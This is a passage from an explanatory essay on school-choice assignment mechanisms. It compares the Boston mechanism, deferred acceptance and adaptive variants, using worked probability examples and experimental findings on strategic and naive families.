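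Still, under deferred acceptance a district can tell every family, as Payzant planned to, "List the schools you like in your true order, and list plenty of them." This advice is right whatever other families do. Advice for the Boston mechanism, such as avoiding a particular school, can stop being good once enough families follow it.

To see what would happen if Boston parents were slow to change their habits, Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues also ran the 2001–02 lists through each mechanism. In kindergarten, 77.9 percent of children got the school they had listed first under the Boston mechanism, 73.7 percent under deferred acceptance and 74.1 percent under top trading cycles. The shares who got one of their top three schools were about the same under each mechanism. Assignments would therefore have changed little if parents had kept strategising out of habit.

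### What a district gives up

The fourth premise is the weakest. Deferred acceptance ignores how strongly families feel about schools, while the Boston mechanism can direct seats to those who want them most, as in the three-student lottery example. Dur and colleagues found that it has another benefit when students are naive. If students reach the equilibrium that is best for the sophisticated ones, the number who get their true first choice can fall but never rises when a student becomes sophisticated. A district that wants to advertise a high number of first choices therefore does best if its families never learn to strategise, but some families must strategise for the mechanism to direct seats to those who want them most.

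Abdulkadiroğlu, Che and Yasuda add a third benefit that bears more directly on fairness. Under the Boston mechanism, some children with priority at a local school do not compete elsewhere, because they risk losing that priority if they list another school first. This leaves more room at other schools for children who live near bad schools or have no priority anywhere.

In the paper's example, six students apply to three schools, a, b and c, with two seats each. Everyone prefers a to b and b to c. One student has priority at each school because she lives in its walk zone. A second student lives a little further away and has no priority.

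| Student | Value of a, b, c | Deferred acceptance | Boston mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near a, with priority | 0.80, 0.20, 0 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| Near a, no priority | 0.80, 0.20, 0 | 0.220 | 0.217 |
| Near b, with priority | 0.55, 0.45, 0 | 0.470 | 0.475 |
| Near b, no priority | 0.55, 0.45, 0 | 0.245 | 0.450 |
| Near c, with priority | 0.55, 0.25, 0.20 | 0.285 | 0.292 |
| Near c, no priority | 0.55, 0.25, 0.20 | 0.285 | 0.292 |

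Under the Boston mechanism, the student near b without priority lists b first and gets it, while the others list truthfully. (The 2009 working paper gives the students near a values of 0.75 and 0.25. With those numbers, the student near a without priority would do better to list b first as well, for a payoff of 0.25 instead of 0.21, so the lists would not be an equilibrium. Values of 0.80 and 0.20 fix this and leave everybody's gains and losses in the same direction.)

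The students near c, the worst school, gain a little because one rival for a has withdrawn, which raises their chance at a from 0.20 to 0.25. But their chance at b falls from 0.30 to 0.08, so their chance of ending up at c rises from 0.50 to 0.67. They come out ahead only because they like c almost as much as b. If c were worth nothing to them, they would do better under deferred acceptance.

Theorem 3 generalises the effect to markets where all children rank the schools alike, each has priority at no more than one school, and the two best schools cannot hold everyone. A child with no priority at either of those two schools can then submit a list under the Boston mechanism that gives her a better chance of getting into one of them than deferred acceptance would. Suppose 100 children apply. School a has 20 seats and 30 children with priority, and school b has 20 seats and 10 children with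 priority. The other 60 have no priority at either.

Under deferred acceptance, a child from this last group has no chance at a. The 60 and the ten local children whom a turned away enter a lottery for the ten spare seats at b, so her chance there is 10/70, or about 14 percent. Under the Boston mechanism, if all the children with priority at a list it first and she lists b first, she competes for the ten spare seats with at most 59 others, because the ten whom a rejects apply to b too late. Her chance is then at least 10/60, or about 17 percent. If some of the children with priority at a list another school first, she may have a chance at a instead.

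She gets this better chance only if she strategises. A naive child from the same neighbourhood lists a first, where she may have no chance, and reaches b in round 2. If ten or more of the other 59 have listed b first, b may well be full by then, in which case her chance there falls from 14 percent to zero. The theorem therefore does little to answer the complaint about naive families, since they are the ones who may miss the better chance.

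A district that wants to open its good schools can also do so more directly by changing the priorities, which it sets. Boston gave priority to children in the walk zone for only half the seats at most schools, and it abandoned walk-zone priorities in 2013 (Mennle and Seuken, 2014, *Trade-offs in School Choice*). If the schools in the six-student example had no priorities, deferred acceptance would give each student a one-third chance of each school. Without having to strategise, the students near c would get into a or b two-thirds of the time and have a payoff of 0.33, more than under the Boston mechanism, but the student who has priority at a would be worse off.

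That leaves strength of preference as the main thing a district can't easily get another way. The measured gains from the Boston mechanism differ between cities and depend on how well families judge their chances. Abdulkadiroğlu, Che and Yasuda accept that the mechanism's lack of strategy-proofness may make it unacceptable. Fairness therefore seems a good enough reason to replace the mechanism where families often misjudge their chances, but it is a weaker reason where nearly everyone gets a school they want and naive families gain too.

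### Giving families better information

The leader of the West Zone Parents Group wanted the district to help parents use the old mechanism better. Basteck and Mantovani tested one form of help in *Aiding Applicants*. Groups of 16 subjects applied for 16 seats at four schools over ten rounds, in two markets with different preferences. In half of the sessions, subjects learned after each round how many people had listed each school first. In the first market, two schools usually filled with first-choice applicants, so most subjects did best to list their favourite first and a less popular school second. Past application numbers can help a family see this.

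| | No information | Past applications shown |
|---|---|---|
| Best responses, first market | 19% | 34% |
| Best responses, second market | 21% | 30% |
| High-ability rate as a multiple of low-ability rate, first market | 4.3 | 1.7 |
| High-ability rate as a multiple of low-ability rate, second market | 2.3 | 1.2 |

The information helped both high- and low-ability subjects find the best list, and the gap between them in doing so narrowed. The schools also became less segregated by ability. But the payoff gap between the two halves did not shrink. Subjects who saw the information misreported their preferences more often, and weaker subjects were more likely to do so in ways that left them worse off than an honest list would have. In the first market, the lowest-scoring fifth of subjects fell further behind the top fifth in finding the best list, and the payoff gap between them grew by about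 two-thirds, a marginally significant increase.

Real families also have to look the information up. Basteck and Mantovani describe research on Wake County, which showed families how many others had applied to each school while applications were still open. Families who checked repeatedly tended to avoid overdemanded schools and were more likely to get a place. A tool like this can widen the gap if the families who use it are the ones who would have strategised anyway.

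A district can also tell families more about their own chances. New York City, which uses deferred acceptance, has shown families their lottery numbers since 2022 and now rates their chances at each high school programme as high, medium or low. In *Priority Transparency, Admission Chances, and Information Acquisition in School Choice*, Artemov and Pan (2026) had laboratory subjects decide whether to pay to find out how much they would like a school. Subjects made fewer mistakes when they knew their exact priority, but some still made poor decisions even when told their admission chances directly.

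Revealing lottery numbers under the Boston mechanism would also turn coarse priorities into strict ones that families know in advance. Pathak and Sönmez found that strategists gain at the expense of naive applicants under these conditions. Revealing the numbers could also eliminate the benefit from strength of preference. Naghizadeh and Wang show how this can happen when each student lists only one school, which makes the two mechanisms identical.

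Suppose that schools a and b have one seat each. Student x values them at 0.9 and 0.1, and student y at 0.55 and 0.45. If neither knows her lottery number, x lists a. An even chance of a is worth only 0.275 to y, so she lists b, and both get in. If they know their numbers, whoever comes first takes a and the other gets b. Each then expects 0.5, which is slightly better for y, who had 0.45, and much worse for x, who had 0.9.

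### Skipping full schools

Other remedies change the mechanism itself. The adaptive Boston mechanism works like the ordinary one, except that a rejected student applies next to the highest-ranked school on her list that still has a free seat, so she doesn't lose a round applying to a full school. In Freiburg, where about 1,000 children a year move to one of ten secondary schools, a rejected child receives a list of the schools with free places and chooses from it.

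Mennle and Seuken illustrate the effect with four students and four schools with one seat each. A single lottery decides all ties, and everyone ranks the schools truthfully. Student 1 ranks them a, b, c, d. Students 2 and 3 rank them a, c, b, d, and student 4 ranks them b, a, c, d. In round 1, student 4 gets b, and the other three compete for a.

If student 1 loses, the ordinary Boston mechanism sends her to b, which is full, while one of the others takes c in the same round. Student 1 then ends up at d, so her overall risk of d is 2/3. The adaptive mechanism sends her straight to c, where she has an even chance, and her risk of d falls to 1/3. But the risk for students 2 and 3 rises from 1/6 to 1/3 each. They are also truthful, so the adaptive version protects one naive student by making two others worse off.

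Student 1 can still gain by strategising. Suppose she values the schools at 4, 3, 1 and 0. If she lists b first and c second, she has a 1/2 chance of b and a 1/4 chance of c under either version.

| Payoff to student 1 | Truthful list | Best list |
|---|---|---|
| Boston mechanism | 1.33 | 1.75 |
| Adaptive Boston mechanism | 1.67 | 1.75 |
| Deferred acceptance | 2.25 | 2.25 |

Her relative gain from sophistication falls from 0.42 to 0.08, but she would do better under deferred acceptance whatever list she submitted. The adaptive mechanism corrects a wasted second choice but not a wasted first choice. In the Boston records, deleting a wasted second choice would have given only 63 of the applicants who missed out a place at a school they listed, so skipping full schools might have directly helped few families.

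The theoretical results are also mixed. With strict priorities, Dur and colleagues proved that the ordinary and adaptive mechanisms are manipulable in exactly the same cases. Under either, a student does at least as well by becoming sophisticated, and those who already strategise prefer her to stay naive. *Partial Strategyproofness* (2014) does find that the two mechanisms' incentives differ when priorities are random. In simulations with preference data from Mexico City's high schools, Mennle and Seuken found that the adaptive mechanism placed more truthful students in their top choices than deferred acceptance did, but fewer than the ordinary Boston mechanism.

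Another variant, the Secure Boston mechanism, addresses lost priority. Basteck and Mantovani describe it as securing a seat for a student at a school where her original priority is high enough. In the example with two strategists, the naive i3 had the highest priority at b but lost the seat because she listed b second. A rule of this kind would keep that seat for her. It would not help a naive child whose priority is too low at every good school.
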